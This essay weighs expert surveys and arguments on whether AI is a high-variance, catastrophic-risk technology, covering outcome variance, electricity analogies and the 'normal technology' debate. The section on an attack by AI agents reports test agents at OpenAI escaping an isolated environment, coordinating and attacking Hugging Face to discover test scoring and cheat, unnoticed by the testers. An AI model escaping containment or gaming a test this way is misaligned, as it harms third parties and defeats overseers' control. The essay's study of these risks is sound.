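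AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The blogger thezvi quotes the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

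*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey, from 2012 and 2013, that used a similar question. On average, respondents gave 24% to extremely good outcomes, 58% to the three middle categories, and 18% to an existential catastrophe. Among a group of the most-cited AI researchers, the average for catastrophe was 8%.

Averages like these can mislead. If half the respondents were certain of paradise and the other half were certain of extinction, the average would look like a wide distribution, although nobody expected one. For a group of forecasters,

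total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' averages

Only the first term measures how uncertain each person thinks the future is, since the second measures disagreement between people. The 2023 answers are useful because many individual researchers gave some probability to both ends of the range of outcomes.

A development can also be high-variance when forecasts of it agree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the extinction question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers were close together, but a 10% chance of extinction still implies a very wide range of outcomes. This agreement is not extra evidence for the 10% figure, because the models probably repeat what was in their training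 data, including published surveys.

### More dangerous than what?

The extinction question doesn't compare a future with AI to one without it. It asks what AI might cause, but not what AI might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that other threats would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe this century without AI, and that AI would reduce this to 3%. If AI itself causes a catastrophe with probability a, and the two risks are independent, the total risk with AI is

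1 − (1 − a)(1 − 0.03)

| Risk from AI itself | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 12.7% |

The 10% is the median in AI Impacts' survey. The 3% is roughly the chance of human extinction from AI this century in an earlier forecasting tournament, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions. At 3%, having AI is only slightly more dangerous than not having it, and a modest change in the assumed benefits would make AI the safer option. If the risk from AI is 10%, AI could reduce the total risk only if the risk without it were higher than that.

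There are good reasons not to rely on either figure. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that differently worded questions produce substantially different answers. The answers are also much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what AI will do. AI Impacts lists expert opinion as an argument for AI risk, but adds that, to its knowledge, none of the groups it cites has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

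More experts expect AI to do serious harm that falls far short of extinction. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance each of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing special was done about them. "Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Someone could accept all of these estimates and still think extinction practically impossible.

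The experts' policy views don't follow directly from their estimates of the risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% said slower, and 29% said at the current speed. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have reached different people, so the difference between their results doesn't show that opinion has changed.

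### Uncertainty about dates

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns when it will arrive. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the 56-year gap is so large.

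Advanced AI is a high-variance development if its outcomes could range widely, even if its arrival date is certain. For example, somebody might be certain that it will arrive in 2040 but have no idea whether humanity will survive it. Somebody who is unsure whether it will arrive in 2040 or 2100, but confident that it will pose little danger, does not think that it is a high-variance development.

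The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes high variance in AI's future capabilities. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. The report describes wide disagreement among experts about whether people might lose control of AI.

AI's arrival date affects the risk within a fixed period. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the risk by 2050 is 5%, although the eventual risk is still 10%. An early arrival could also raise the eventual risk, because people would have less time to make the technology safe. In 2016, AI Impacts' survey respondents expected a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better than people within 45 years, and by 2024 respondents expected the same chance within 18 years.

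### An attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack at the time, and that other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

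The attack happened because the agents were trying to do well in a test, and breaking the rules was one way to do so. A small change that morning might have altered the messages, but the reason for the attack would have remained. In Friederich's terms this is an insensitive cause, because it can operate in many different circumstances, so the attack was not a butterfly effect. The similar incidents at other companies suggest an ongoing hazard rather than a single accident.

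AI could also widen the distribution of outcomes if many systems make the same mistake at once. Suppose a country uses 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in a crisis. On average, ten will make it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of more than 30 mistakes is less than one in a million. But if all 1,000 are copies of the same model facing the same situation, they may either all make the mistake or all avoid it. The average is then still ten, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 mistakes at once, and the variance is a thousand times larger. This is a mean-preserving spread, and it leads to much more harm if the country can cope with 30 mistakes but not with 1,000. The July agents were somewhere between these extremes, since many of them didn't join the attack.

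*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the steps that would typically lie between an incident like the July attack and extinction. The hazard must have real effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, civilisation must suffer a catastrophe, and people must then fail to recover. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The July attack had real effects on one company, but OpenAI then contained the agents, so we can learn little from it about the later steps.

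Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everybody within ten years above 10% but considers the risk from today's models low. He worries about much more capable systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

How much the attack should change anyone's estimate depends on how likely it was if AI will turn out to be safe. Suppose you previously thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. If you considered an attack like this 90% likely in that case and 60% likely otherwise, your estimate should rise to

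(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7.3%

These numbers are invented, but the method explains why people disagree about such incidents. Someone who expects embarrassing security failures in every new kind of software will give similar figures for both cases, and so will learn almost nothing from this incident.

### Electricity and other bundles

Grace and Young compare AI with electricity to argue that a huge impact can be harmless. They point out that "AI" covers many technologies, so we should expect it to have large impacts. Producing electricity worldwide also has large impacts compared with stopping, but nobody regards power companies as a threat to human survival.

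The example of continuing to produce electricity weakens the large-impacts argument less than it seems to. If production stopped tomorrow, water pumps, hospitals and food supplies would fail and a great many people would die, so continuing it makes a catastrophe less likely. The argument is about introducing something new, so the fairer comparison is with the introduction of electricity in the 19th century.

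It is harder to judge whether electricity was a high-variance development, because the answer depends on which consequences we attribute to it. Electric light and refrigeration have saved many lives, but the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. Most people attribute the danger of nuclear war to nuclear weapons rather than electricity. If we had counted the bomb as part of "electrical technology", we might have concluded that the technology was high-variance. Similarly, if somebody uses a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, we could count the result as a risk from AI or from biotechnology.

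Bundling technologies into one development can also make it look safer or more dangerous, depending on how their effects combine. Suppose 100 independent technologies each have a normally distributed value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Each has a 31% chance of doing more harm than good. The bundle's mean is 100 times as large, at 100, but its standard deviation is only 10 times as large, at 20, so its chance of doing more harm than good is about one in 3.5 million.

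But the benefits of some technologies can't make up for an extinction caused by another. If each of the 100 technologies has an independent 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance that at least one will do so is 9.5%. It would then be more helpful to find the dangerous ones than to argue about them as a group. A spam filter, for example, has little in common with an agent that can break into computers. They are harder to assess separately when both use the same general-purpose model, since a flaw in that model could affect both.

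An AI researcher on the forum LessWrong accepts both claims of the large-impacts argument. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* treats AI as a multiplier of everything people do, good and bad. In reply to a different argument, that AI will intensify competition, the researcher says that one could argue the same about electricity. We can work out what a multiplier would imply. Let the value of what people do follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let a catastrophe be anything below −4. AI multiplies the value by m:

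| m | Average | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1% |

The average outcome improves, but a catastrophe becomes much more likely. This seems to be the best argument that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. It doesn't require explaining how AI works, and it excludes the trip for milk because that trip doesn't multiply anything.

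However, the table assumes that people can withstand no more harm than before. If AI also multiplies their ability to withstand harm, so that the threshold moves from −4 to −4m, the probability of catastrophe doesn't change. Whether defences keep up depends on the threat. Testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes longer than designing one, for instance, so AI may speed up attackers more than defenders. But in software, AI could find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

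### Normal technology

The most developed case for treating AI like electricity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Safety rules and the need for testing should slow adoption further in high-stakes work.

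If they are right, society will make the change in many small steps and can correct mistakes between them. The total impact could then be large even if the distribution of outcomes is narrow. They also distinguish capability from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. They expect familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs to keep people in control. For risks that nobody can quantify, they recommend making society more resilient, which is like moving the threshold in the multiplier example.

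In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted earlier technologies, and that AI able to do research could remove many of the obstacles to further progress. In a joint article later that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it became far more capable and general, but that AI this advanced would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how capable AI will become, and how soon.

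The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against relying on familiar controls, because one of them, isolating the agents, failed without the testers noticing. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the failure happened during a test and that people learned from it, which is how engineers have made other technologies safer. The evidence against their view would be much stronger if failures kept getting worse despite the lessons.

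### Fear of change in general

In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that our descendants would have strange values and far greater powers even without AI, just as we would seem strange to our distant ancestors. He thinks AI may only make this happen sooner, so people who object to a future that humans like themselves don't control should object to almost any distant future.

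This affects how we read the surveys, because AI Impacts' question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Hanson's argument is fairly strong against worries about disempowerment. If our values will lose their influence anyway, AI adds little to the probability of that, and it isn't obvious that losing it would be a catastrophe. But his argument doesn't address the fear that AI will kill everyone now alive, since ordinary cultural change wouldn't do that.

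The speed of change may matter too. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an essay on a personal website, claims that AI will probably change life more, in a short time, than anything since the dawn of our species. It argues that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries and companies want different things, so the result could be very bad for people. This improves on the large-impacts argument because it gives a reason for the danger, and Hanson can't dismiss it by pointing out that slow change would eventually change life just as much. But the essay concludes only that a bad outcome is possible, and deliberately gives no probability. AI Impacts notes a weakness in a similar argument about speed, which is that AI could also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

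### When nobody can foresee the outcome

Tyler Cowen, another economist, draws the opposite lesson from large impacts. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that AI will bring back the radical uncertainty people lived with for most of history. Nobody can foresee its long-run effects, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. Extinction is one remote possibility among many, so we should not give it special weight just because we can imagine it. Cowen adds that destruction is easier to picture than a complicated new order, so people who keep arguing about the far future talk themselves into pessimism. He thinks we should go ahead with AI.

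Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023; MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to infer that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching the Earth, we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless because we had no idea what it was for. Alexander also says that if you know nothing about whether a claim is true, you should give it a probability of 50%.

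Alexander is right about the fallacy, but the 50% rule has the same problem as the red book example. If we divide the future into "extinction" and "survival", extinction gets a probability of one half. If we divide it into a hundred kinds of future, extinction gets one in a hundred. Cowen's claim that extinction is one possibility among many has the same problem in reverse. The number of futures we can list depends on how finely we divide them, and is not evidence of how likely any of them is.

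The spaceship is frightening mainly because of what we know about its builders, rather than because its effects are uncertain. They can cross interstellar space, so they are probably far more powerful than we are, and they have come here on purpose. A passing comet could have equally unpredictable effects on the weather a century from now, but nobody would fear it for that reason. To show that AI resembles the spaceship rather than the comet, we have to make claims about its abilities or goals, which the large-impacts argument was supposed not to need.

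From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against the intuition that we should always give an unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance, on the grounds that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

This arithmetic holds only if the coins are independent. If they are glued so that they all land the same way, the chance of all heads is one half, however many there are. Copies of one AI model may be more like the glued coins. And even if the true probability is close to 0 or 1, we may not know which. Someone who is 95% confident that it is close to 0 should still give the disaster a chance of about 5%. The essay answers a similar reply by saying that such doubts need evidence. That is fair, but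 a confident claim that the probability is near 0 needs evidence too.

### Once specific routes are on the table

Most people who worry about AI have something more specific in mind than large impacts. These are four of the other arguments on AI Impacts' list, each with one of the objections given there:

| Route | How AI could lead to catastrophe | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous inventions | AI speeds up the development of harmful technologies and gives more people access to them | Developing such a technology may not make its use likely |
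| Misaligned agents | Highly capable systems gain power and pursue goals that are bad for people | It is unclear that AI will tend to have such goals |
| Concentrated power | AI lets some people bring about a future that most others consider catastrophic | This applies to anything that gives people power |
| Competition | AI intensifies rivalries that push everybody into taking risks | It is unclear how AI will affect most rivalries |

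None of the four follows from the size of AI's impact, and each can be studied with its own kind of evidence. No test covers large impacts in general, but tests can show whether a model helps amateurs make a virus, and incidents like the July attack can show whether agents stay within their limits.

The large-impacts argument shouldn't raise a risk estimate that already includes these routes. Grace and Young warn in a footnote that the arguments on their list often don't describe independent scenarios or rely on independent evidence. Someone might accept a risk of about 3% because of the large-impacts argument, then estimate a 4% risk from the four routes together. Adding these figures to get 7% would count an engineered pandemic twice, because it is one of the ways AI's impact could be large.

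One commenter on the From the New World essay reached a low-percentage estimate by adding up specific scenarios, including a model trained towards the wrong goal and a destructive system built deliberately. The commenter then wondered whether those small probabilities had good arguments behind them or came from a reluctance ever to say zero. The large-impacts argument can't settle this, because it gives no reason to choose 1% rather than 0.001% for any of the scenarios.

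The size of AI's impact can still be some evidence of dangers that nobody has listed. A technology that affects nearly everything people do can go wrong in more ways than one with a single narrow use, and its inventors are less likely to have thought of them all. But AI could also protect people in ways that nobody has listed, and electricity had unlisted dangers too. To say that AI's unlisted dangers are worse than electricity's, we would have to point to features that electricity lacks, such as the ability to make plans and act on them without anyone's permission.
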